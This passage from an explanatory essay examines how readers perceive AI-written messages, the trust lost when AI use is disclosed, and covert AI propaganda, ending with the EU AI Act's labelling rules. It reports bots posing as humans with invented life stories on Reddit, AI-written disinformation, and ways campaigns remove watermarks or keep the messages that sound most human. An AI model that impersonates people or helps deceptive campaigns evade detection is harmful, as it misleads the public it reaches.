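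Zhu and Molnar call these impressions "overly positive", partly because 45.7% of the participants had used a chatbot within the past two weeks to write or edit a message to someone else. That description fits readers who had no suspicion at all, but it is less accurate for those who put the chance of AI use at 19%. Participants had used AI for messages on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, or 16% of days, and presumably not for every message they sent on those days. An estimate of 19% may therefore be about right, or even too high, for an ordinary message, though it is probably too low for a polished email of more than 200 words.

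The participants knew that other people use chatbots, and on average they guessed that 42% of Americans had at some time used one to write or edit a message. That guess was probably too high, since a national survey that Zhu and Molnar cite found that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI for any purpose in August 2024, three months before the experiment. An overestimate would also fit the research described in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026), in which people greatly overestimated how much others rely on AI compared with themselves. Zhu and Molnar treat the guess as an underestimate because a larger share of their own participants had used a chatbot for messages in a fortnight, but people who take online surveys for money use AI more than most.

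People can thus believe that AI use is widespread and still not consider it when they read an email. Zhu and Molnar compare this to a May 2021 experiment in which people judged a stranger more harshly for eating in a restaurant if they knew he was unvaccinated against COVID-19. If nobody mentioned vaccination, they judged him as though he were vaccinated, but they were more critical when prompted to think about whether he was. Participants also thought their own friends, relatives and colleagues used AI for messages less than other Americans did (34% against 42%), so people may be least likely to question the messages that matter most to them.

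Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that a second experiment, about seven months later, gave the same result with 654 new participants. It used a post about an internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. Readers who were told nothing about how the text was written assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer.

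In an article for The Conversation, Molnar reports that people who used AI at least every other day were no more sceptical than anyone else when they didn't know it had been used, and penalised it slightly less when they did. Practice makes heavy users better at detecting AI, but they seem to use the skill that Russell and colleagues measured only when they have a reason to.

These experiments used imaginary senders, and participants had nothing to lose by believing them. Dolan reports that Molnar and Zhu are now testing whether high stakes or a bad experience make people more vigilant. Molnar already sees vigilance in universities, where checking for AI has become part of teaching and students have sued over false accusations. A charity's donors have fewer reasons to check, but someone about to leave the charity a house in her will might read its letters more carefully.

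### Suspicion in a mixed crowd

Readers become suspicious when they know that human and machine texts are mixed together. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) found this in three experiments with Airbnb host profiles. Humans had written the profiles, as Mitrevska and colleagues note, but the researchers told some participants that AI had written them. Participants who thought that every profile came from AI trusted the hosts as much as usual. Those who thought they were seeing a mixture trusted a host less if the profile was labeled as AI-written or if they suspected that it was. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect.

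A likely reason is that when only some profiles are AI-written, readers take an AI profile as a sign that the host didn't make the effort other hosts did. They have no reason to think this if the website uses AI to write everyone's profile. Kirk and Givi found a smaller penalty among people who thought AI writes most marketing messages, which fits this explanation. The explanation also suggests that suspicion should be greatest when chatbots are common enough for readers to think of them but human writing is still common enough for readers to expect it.

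Labeling some AI-generated texts could make unlabeled ones more believable. Mitrevska and colleagues describe research in which putting warnings on disputed claims made the items without warnings more believable, even after the researchers had explained how they assigned the warnings. If readers treat AI labels the same way, a charity's unlabeled chatbot-written letter would become more believable when other charities label theirs.

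Cao and Li's October 2026 study found that signs of AI made apologies and thank-you letters seem less sincere. Cao and Li also tested whether suspicion passes from one message to the next. Lee describes their two preregistered experiments, published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*. In the first, 546 people played an instructor on an education website who receives a student's apology. In the second, 561 people played a teacher who receives a thank-you letter. Most participants were Chinese university students aged 18 to 24. The message carried a clear sign of AI involvement, an ambiguous sign or none.

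Clear signs of AI reduced perceived sincerity more than ambiguous ones did. The effect sizes, measured as partial eta squared, were 0.138 for the apology and 0.089 for the thanks. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings associated with the AI cue once other factors in the experiment are set aside. By convention, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 is a large one.

Participants who had first watched a 90-second video about AI in everyday conversation were also more suspicious of the next message they read, even though it contained no sign of AI. Greater suspicion was associated with lower ratings of the message's sincerity and, in the thank-you experiment, with less willingness to return the gratitude. Cao and Li call this a sequential Replicant Effect.

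The finding is compatible with Zhu and Molnar's, although the two look like opposites, because Cao and Li's suspicious readers had just watched a video about AI, while nothing had prompted Zhu and Molnar's readers to think about it. Even in Zhu and Molnar's experiment, reading about chatbots and learning that the email could have come from one lowered Alex's score by 0.30. Readers seem not to suspect AI by default, but to become suspicious easily once reminded of it. As Lee points out, it is unknown how long that suspicion lasts in real relationships, and a student playing a teacher for a few minutes has no history with the sender. A donor who reads a news story about fake appeals a few hours before opening Marta's letter is in roughly the same position as the people who saw the video.

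### Accusations in the wild

Amazon customers write reviews without prompting from researchers. In February and March 2026, Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestselling books. A language model scored how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book, and its scores closely matched a check by hand.

Only 38 of the reviews, or 4.4%, made the accusation. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category. But the 35.1% represents 13 of just 37 reviews, and all 13 were of the same three titles, so it may reflect those titles more than the subject. Dibia deliberately gathered unhappy reviews, so the 4.4% can't be used to estimate how many readers suspect AI. Satisfied readers may never have wondered whether AI was used, and some disappointed readers may have suspected it without saying so in a review.

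The subject of a book seems to affect what readers blame. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, Dibia found that 13.0% of those about AI books also blamed AI authorship, compared with 4.4% of those about gardening, self-help and history books. Readers of a book on chatbots have chatbots in mind, much like the students who watched the video. But AI books may also be more likely to contain machine-written text, and Dibia couldn't check which books did.

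Two of the accusations were certainly wrong, because the books dated from 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT existed. "AI-generated" has apparently become a way of calling prose generic, whoever wrote it. Of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify by their main reason, 8 were based on style, 7 on shallowness and 7 on nothing. Only 7 had stronger evidence, such as a visibly artificial picture or an author who didn't seem to exist.

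It isn't clear that the accusations reduced the books' sales. The most frequently accused book, a self-published guide, was accused in 9 of its 18 sampled critical reviews and still averaged 4.1 stars. Accused books ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the rest. However, Dibia took every book from those lists, so the sample would exclude any book that suspicion had kept off them.

Some readers stop reading a text as soon as they suspect AI. They call this "AI;DR", short for "AI; didn't read", after the older "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). *AI;DR* (Furze, 2026) traces the phrase to a joke on the social network Mastodon in September 2024. It caught on in February 2026, after a safety researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a long public letter and a developer replied that it was "kinda ai;dr" because of how some of the sentences sounded. Two days later, a blog post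 with the phrase as its title reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

In Furze's account, readers who say "TL;DR" are complaining that a text takes too long to read, while those who say "AI;DR" think that nobody spent any time writing it and that they therefore needn't spend time reading it. This reasoning extends the costly-signal argument from apologies to attention. It affects persuasion directly, because readers who stop at the second sentence never see the evidence.

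The penalty also falls on people who use AI with care. Furze compares them to volunteers in a 1990s experiment who tapped out the rhythms of famous songs for listeners to name. The tappers could hear the tunes in their heads and expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but listeners recognised only 3 out of 120. A writer who has fed a chatbot her own notes and rejected most of its suggestions knows how much of the result is hers, but her reader sees only the sentences. Readers who treat words such as "delve" as signs of AI will also wrongly suspect plenty of human writers, because the models learned those words from people.

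A phrase that spread among programmers is weak evidence of how a retired donor reads her mail. Together with the book reviews and Molnar's remarks about universities, it suggests that suspicion is concentrated among people who already talk about AI a lot.

### Recognising a machine and choosing it anyway

Suspicion matters less if people like the AI-generated content. In Meguellati and colleagues' experiment, participants first chose which of two adverts they preferred, and 59.1% chose the AI-generated one. They learned only afterwards that AI had generated one of the adverts, and then tried to identify it.

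| | Chose the AI advert | Chose the human advert | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the AI advert | 235 | 232 | 50.3% |
| Mistook the human advert for AI | 238 | 95 | 71.5% |

The gap between the two groups is 21.2 percentage points. Meguellati and colleagues conclude that AI adverts beat human ones even after this loss, because 50.3% of the participants who identified the AI advert preferred it, while only 40.9% of all participants chose a human advert. Those percentages describe different sets of people. Among those who identified the AI advert, 49.7% preferred the human one, so the two were nearly tied. The AI adverts won overall by 146 votes, and 143 of those came from people who had mixed up the two adverts.

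The 21.2 points may not measure a penalty for recognition either, because participants chose before anybody mentioned AI. Some may have recognised the AI advert and disliked it, but others may have disliked an advert first and then concluded that AI made it. Of the participants, 59% said the advert they had rejected was the AI one. The book reviewers' habit of calling weak prose "AI-generated" also suggests that people attribute work they dislike to AI.

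Still, the advert did well to tie when people could tell it was AI-generated. But people don't expect a phone advert to be sincere, and participants were choosing between two pictures with no money at stake. The charity can therefore take some reassurance about using AI for its posters, but little about using it for condolence letters, which readers expect to be sincere.

### Will suspicion fade or spread?

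One forecast is that people will get used to AI writing and stop minding it. Lee compares it to spellchecking, since nobody thinks less of an apology because it was spellchecked. The Replicant Effect supports the forecast in theory, since the distrust disappeared when participants thought every profile came from AI. Molnar found that heavy users penalised disclosed AI a little less, but this is weak support because people who dislike AI writing are also less likely to become heavy users.

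The rival forecast is that readers will start to doubt everybody, including people who write their own letters. The accusations against books from 2018 and 2019 are small examples, as is the suspicion Cao and Li found towards a message with no sign of AI. De Vos (2026), in *The rise of AI suspicion*, thinks such judgements already shape how people approach news, social media, art and books.

Zhu and Molnar's formula gives a rough estimate of how much this suspicion would lower a human writer's score. If readers think there is a probability *p* that a chatbot wrote his text, his score falls by *p* × 1.33. At 19% he loses about 0.26, and at 50% he loses 0.67, half of what he would lose by saying that a chatbot had written all of it. He can't count on better writing to avoid the loss, because readers who associate polish with machines might trust him even less.

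Public concern about AI has grown as its use has spread. *Using Gen-AI in internal communications* (Jackson, 2026) cites an August 2026 Pew Research Center finding that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Concern rose fastest among adults under 30. Younger participants in Zhu and Molnar's experiment used chatbots for messages slightly more than older ones did, so familiarity doesn't seem to guarantee acceptance. But the Pew question covers AI in general, and people who worry about losing their jobs to it may not mind receiving messages written with it. The use of AI for personal messages is growing, but senders still feel guilty about it, according to Associated Press' *‘I had AI write my breakup text’* (2026).

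Both forecasts could come true for different kinds of writing. AI may become unremarkable in delivery notices. But readers would still learn less about the sender from an apology written with AI, so they might grow used to the practice without valuing the apology more.

The best evidence is that ordinary readers suspect almost nothing when they read everyday messages, but that evidence is becoming dated. Zhu and Molnar ran their experiments in November 2024 and mid-2025, before "AI;DR" caught on. If a repeat today found that readers told nothing about who or what wrote the message rated Alex clearly below a confirmed human writer, that would be the first good sign that suspicion had spread to everyday correspondence.

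## Does distrust restrain deceptive campaigns or honest ones?

Readers rarely suspect that a chatbot wrote something unless they are reminded of the possibility. Distrust of AI writing therefore hurts senders who disclose that they use AI, senders who get caught, and occasionally human writers who are falsely suspected. A charity that labels its AI-written letters can expect to lose some trust, which it could often avoid by saying nothing. A covert propaganda campaign doesn't disclose its use of AI, so it loses trust only if someone exposes it.

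### What it costs to admit using AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona measured this loss in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that trust fell in every experiment when someone disclosed using AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when adverts disclosed it, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. The experiments averaged nearly 400 participants each, so such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance. However, losing trust doesn't always mean losing influence, since AI labels can leave the persuasive effect of a factual argument almost unchanged.

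Trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had checked its output. This is compatible with Kirk and Givi's finding that readers object less, but still object, when AI only edits a message. People who often used AI themselves also trusted disclosers less. Trust fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use, for example through an AI detector.

Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust in terms of legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing things in a proper and accepted way. They say in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that people still expect human effort in writing, thinking and innovating. Their later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into three judgements: whether the person works in a typical way, whether they are committed to the job and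 whether they are authentic.

The researchers first asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who said she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Of these, 76 had concerns and explained them. Their answers matched the three judgements well, but the questions were leading. For instance, the researchers defined moral legitimacy as doing things that are right "and sincere", and people asked about it mostly discussed authenticity.

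The second study was an experiment in which 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read the managing director's letter dismissing a colleague. Half of them saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their trust in him averaged 2.38, compared with 2.81 in the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.04 to 0.82, so the true loss of trust could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate, but a replication found the same pattern. Many people also think a manager should write a dismissal letter himself.

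Analysed separately, lower typicality accounted for 0.37 points of lost trust, lower authenticity for 0.52 and lower commitment for 0.63. These figures overlap, since they add up to 1.52 points and trust fell by only 0.43. The figure for commitment is larger than the whole loss, which leaves

−0.43 − (−0.63) = +0.20 points.

People who learned about ChatGPT therefore trusted the director slightly more than his apparent lack of commitment would predict. The extra trust could be a small reward for honesty. Schilke told Ober that openness can earn trust, but that the penalty for what it reveals may outweigh the gain. The extra trust could also be noise, because the researchers did not randomly assign perceptions of commitment.

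Schilke and Reimann expect the loss of trust to shrink if AI use comes to seem normal, because people will have less reason to wonder about commitment and authenticity. Nobody knows yet whether that will happen.

### Disclose or conceal

A sender who cares only about trust can compare two expected costs. Let *d* be the trust lost by disclosing, *e* the trust lost if somebody else exposes the AI use, and *q* the probability of exposure. Concealment costs *q* × *e* on average, so it is cheaper whenever

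*q* < *d* / *e*.

Suppose readers' trust in the charity starts at 100 points. Disclosure lowers it by 18 points, in line with the experiment on adverts, and exposure lowers it by 30, which is an invented figure. The charity then loses less trust on average by concealing than by disclosing if the chance of exposure is below 18 / 30, or 60%. If the chance is 5%, concealment loses it 1.5 points on average, a twelfth of the loss from disclosure.

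A harsher punishment for concealment wouldn't change this much. At a 5% chance of exposure, getting caught would have to reduce trust by more than 360 points before disclosure lost less trust on average, and trust can fall by at most 100 points. The University of Arizona article suggests that being upfront may be the better policy because exposure is so damaging, but for a single message, that holds only if exposure is also fairly likely.

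Charities write to the same people for years, however, which makes honesty look better. If each of 20 letters has an independent 5% chance of exposing the charity, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

The charity can now expect to lose 0.64 × 30, or about 19 points, by concealing its use of AI, slightly more than the 18 it would lose by disclosing it. This assumes donors mark the charity down only once for using AI, not with every letter.

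A covert campaign has no such relationship to protect. Its accounts pretend to be ordinary people, so a label would ruin them. If a platform removes one account, the campaign can open another. The next table compares the two kinds of sender, again with invented numbers.

| Sender | Trust lost by disclosing | Trust lost if exposed | Concealment is cheaper if the chance of exposure is |
|---|---|---|---|
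| Charity sending one letter | 18 | 30 | Below 60% |
| Charity whose exposure would make the news | 18 | 90 | Below 20% |
| Campaign with disposable accounts | 80 | 10 | Anything at all |

Better detection could therefore lead the charity to be honest, but it could only expose the campaign more often and make it spend more on new accounts.

The calculation leaves out the charity's duty not to mislead its donors, which holds even if nobody ever finds out. It also leaves out people who wrote every word themselves, who can be falsely accused of using AI and suffer the same penalty as people caught hiding it.

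Schilke and Reimann think the threat of exposure could make people obey a rule requiring them to disclose AI use, if organisations enforced it with tools such as AI detectors. They warn that without strong enforcement, the burden would fall on those who comply. Detectors are an unreliable way to enforce such a rule, because they catch careless users much more easily than people who have trained a model to imitate a particular author.

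### Campaigns that never disclose

AI-written propaganda can persuade readers who don't know where it came from. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write articles making the same points. They tested both sets on 8,221 Americans in late 2021. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. The AI version could match the original when a person improved the instructions or picked the best output.

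GPT-3 is now an old model, and readers agreed with these claims immediately after reading a single article, without seeing an opposing view. The experiment still shows that propagandists had little need for a better model even then, because GPT-3's text was nearly as persuasive as their own and much cheaper to produce.

Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, studied DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news source and began using OpenAI's models in September 2023. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, these articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The website also changed in other ways over time, so the comparison isolates AI's contribution less cleanly than a randomised trial would.

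Readers' distrust of AI didn't protect them from DCWeekly, because the site attributed its articles to invented journalists. One of its false stories said that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid. BBC News reported in December 2023 that members of the US Congress had repeated it. People who heard the story from a politician had no AI text to examine.

The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit came closest to testing undisclosed AI in ordinary conversation. Over about four months from November 2024, researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written replies in r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The bots claimed human identities and experiences, with one posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

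People on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as the human baseline. The draft also reports that users never raised the concern that AI had written the comments. Users found out in April 2025, when the forum's moderators announced what the researchers had told them.

Users were furious, and the moderators complained to the university. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. In this case, distrust led to consequences for researchers who had revealed their own deception, which a propagandist would not have done.

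The figures deserve caution because the team never published a full paper for others to examine. The human comments were also a weak comparison, since users chose when to reply and some only wanted to ask a question or make a joke, whereas the bots always tried to persuade. The experiment compared different ways of tailoring the replies but did not randomly assign invented life stories, so nobody can tell how much those stories helped or whether a generic argument might have done nearly as well.

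### How much attention covert campaigns get

Campaigns that AI developers have caught seem much less successful. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial service had run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X for several clients. The service used Anthropic's model Claude to write comments and decide when a persona should like or share a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral.

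OpenAI's June 2025 threat report describes covert campaigns linked to countries including China, Russia, Iran and the Philippines. Most of the campaigns attracted little genuine engagement. Ben Nimmo, who investigated them for the company, told NPR that they had not generally gained more engagement by using AI.

Readers' distrust shouldn't get the credit for this, because a post that hardly anyone sees can't persuade people, whether or not they would have believed it. AI makes it easy to write 10,000 comments, but a new account still has no followers. The Zurich bots found readers by posting where people had asked for a reply, and DCWeekly's yacht story found them by reaching politicians who already had an audience. Platforms also remove accounts. Lee said that Reddit had detected many of the Zurich accounts, which makes automated enforcement a more plausible restraint than suspicious readers.

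The developers' reports are limited evidence because they cover only the campaigns that companies detect, and may miss the most careful campaigns. Likes and shares also don't measure persuasion, since a reader can change her mind without clicking anything. The reports date from 2025, when models were less capable of running accounts by themselves. Developers also have some interest in saying that misuse of their products achieved little, though they publish details that outsiders can check.

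Distrust can even help people who deceive the public. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes the liar's dividend, in which someone escapes blame by dismissing real evidence as fake. Suppose a developer built houses on Marta's flood plain against official advice, and the charity publishes a genuine photograph of them under water. If people know how easily AI makes such pictures, the developer can say this one "looks like AI". He only needs to make readers unsure, not prove the photograph is fake. The more people distrust images in general, the better this works.

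### Letting AI edit

An honest charity could reduce its losses by having a person write the letter and a chatbot improve it. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) supports this as far as the text itself goes. In the study, 69 people with machine-learning expertise rated summaries of research papers. They preferred summaries that a person had written and AI had then edited, followed by purely human summaries and then purely AI ones.

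The "editing" was substantial, because the researchers told the model to rewrite each summary according to guidelines. Humans supplied the content, so the model didn't have to work it out from the full paper. The fully automatic summaries came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is now old, and a current one might do better. A research summary doesn't need to express feelings, so the result is more relevant to the charity's annual report than to its condolence letters.

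Readers couldn't reliably tell which summaries involved AI, but they generally rated a summary higher if they believed it was human work. An honest sender may therefore gain from AI editing and then lose some of that gain by disclosing it.

Karabelnicoff and Madsen, in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, estimated the size of that loss for office emails. They recruited 308 professionals in Britain, the United States and Canada and analysed the answers of 232. Each participant read four exchanges in which an employee at a marketing agency asked a colleague for advice. People had written all the emails, but half of the participants saw "(Edited by ChatGPT)" in the sign-off. The researchers also varied whether the colleague was reliable and whether the advice came with evidence. Participants rated how likely the employee was to follow the advice before and after reading the exchange.

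| What changed in the email | Effect on the rating (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| "(Edited by ChatGPT)" in the sign-off | −7.2 |
| Strong argument instead of a weak one | +18.7 |
| Reliable colleague instead of an unreliable one | +20.9 |

Crediting ChatGPT did not detectably change how much participants cared about the argument or the colleague. By these estimates, a reliable colleague who admits to using ChatGPT is about 14 points more persuasive than an unreliable one who doesn't mention it. That favours established charities, because a new charity with no reputation loses the same 7 points and has less to offset the loss.

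The participants were predicting what a fictional employee would do, as in the study of Robert and his stomach drug. The 7 points therefore probably reflect how people expect others to react to an AI credit more than how much it would change their own minds.

### Credits that say who did what

"Edited by ChatGPT" could mean that the software fixed two commas or that it invented the closing paragraph. In a fuller credit, the charity could explain that Marta told her story to a volunteer, a chatbot shortened it and Marta approved the final version. Readers who worry that the charity made no effort, or that the words aren't Marta's, would have a direct answer.

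LeeYouk's study, published in November 2026, tested detailed credits for pictures. Two creators and four viewers helped shape the design. One creator, who worked on a finance and economics magazine, had used AI to extend pictures to fit the page but hadn't disclosed it. The creator considered the edits minor and feared that a label would make people think AI had made the entire post and scroll past. A blanket label can thus discourage creators from disclosing even edits they consider minor.

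In the resulting system, creators can mark which parts of a picture AI changed and explain how and why. Viewers can see the original picture, the creator's past disclosures and an automatic detector's result. They can also blur the generated parts. LeeYouk tried it with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using posts about the US-Iran conflict.

Creators said the credits helped them explain their decisions precisely, and viewers used the credits and past disclosures to judge whether to trust a post. But viewers who approved of a disclosure did not consistently trust what the picture showed. That seems sensible, since an honest creator can still illustrate a false story. The study had 15 people in each group, so it can show how people use such credits but not how much trust the credits would restore across a large audience.

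Disclosing more about AI use can also reduce trust. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, examined how much news organisations should say about their use of AI. According to LeeYouk's summary, detailed disclosures made readers check sources more but reduced their trust and subscriptions, even though readers preferred having the detail. A newspaper that gave readers the detail they asked for could therefore lose some of them. Checking sources is still a good habit, and it is less of a risk to a publisher whose sources are accurate.

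The reason given for using AI also matters. *Perceived Legitimacy Matters* (Li and Lu, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,171 people in which AI-generated news images lowered trust in the news organisation compared with real photographs, whatever the disclosure said. People responded better when the organisation said it wanted to protect victims' privacy than when it said it wanted to save money or gave no reason. If Marta doesn't want her neighbours to recognise her, the charity can truthfully say so under a generated portrait, but it would still do better with a real photograph of somebody willing to appear.

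Finally, the charity could test whether its letters sound artificial before sending them, since human writing evidently can. Karabelnicoff and Madsen tested their emails this way, asking 70 people to rate each one from 1, "definitely human-written", to 5, "definitely AI-generated". The average ratings ranged from 1.69 to 3.41, although people had written all the emails.

A test with 70 readers is reasonably precise. If ratings of a letter have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% margin of error is about 0.28 points. But asking about AI makes readers suspicious, so the charity should first ask a separate group whether the letter seems sincere, without mentioning machines. Karabelnicoff and Madsen did not test whether rewriting an artificial-sounding email makes it more persuasive. A covert campaign can also test its messages on readers this way and keep the ones that sound most human.

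### What European law requires

The charity may not be free to choose, because Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules on disclosing the use of AI. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, who use them in their work. The table follows the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. All five duties apply as of December 2026.

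| Duty | Who must act | Main exceptions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with an AI | Providers | Cases where it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video | Providers | Help with standard editing; source code | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployers | Some law-enforcement uses | 2 August 2026 |
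| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | A lighter duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works | 2 August 2026 |
| Label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | Text under human review or editorial control, if somebody holds editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

The later date comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gave providers of systems on the market before August four extra months to add the marks. Breaking the rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Text written before August isn't automatically exempt. The law firm Peterka & Partners explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, whether a text on a matter of public interest needs a label depends on its publication date.

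Suppose Marta's charity also works in Ireland. A chatbot on its website would have to identify itself as AI at the start of the conversation, unless that was obvious. A realistic AI-generated picture of Marta's street under water would need a visible disclosure. An AI-written web article about flood defences would also need a label, unless somebody had properly reviewed it and the charity took editorial responsibility. The European Commission says a proper review must examine the substance, so correcting the spelling wouldn't be enough.

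By contrast, a private condolence letter or personal thank-you note would need no visible label, because it isn't published to inform the public. The law therefore doesn't require labels on the kinds of message whose readers seem to care most about who wrote them. Its purpose is to protect public debate, and it wasn't meant to settle whether people should be told that a chatbot wrote a personal message they received.

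Because of the exception for reviewed text, publishers that label only what they must will label only articles that nobody responsible has checked, and readers would be right to trust those articles less. An unlabelled article might still be mostly machine-written, so the lack of a label doesn't prove that a person wrote it.

The legal duty to identify a chatbot doesn't require anyone to reveal its instructions, and people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment resisted only after seeing the instructions. A campaign could therefore comply with this part of the law without making its chatbot any less persuasive.

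The AI Act is harder to enforce against deceptive campaigns that ignore it. It covers providers outside Europe if people use their systems' output in the EU, but authorities can fine only an operator they can identify. The Act does not cover somebody who shares a deepfake in a purely personal capacity.

The machine-readable marks could do more to restrain deceptive campaigns, because the provider adds them whether or not the user is honest. In the earlier calculation, they would raise *q*, the chance of exposure. A campaign can still avoid them by running a downloadable model with the marking software removed, or by retyping the text.

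Labeling also depends on platforms using the marks they receive. LeeYouk cites Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, in which only 61% of test uploads with standard AI signals received a label. Platforms had labeled 33% of the posts that experts had identified as deepfakes in high-risk settings.

Patchy labelling may hurt honest campaigns and help deceptive ones. In research by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, which LeeYouk also describes, labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But the labels also made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI-generated images. If the charity labels its illustration of a real flood while a fraudster uses an old photograph to illustrate an invented flood, the labels could reduce donations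 to the charity and help the fraudster.
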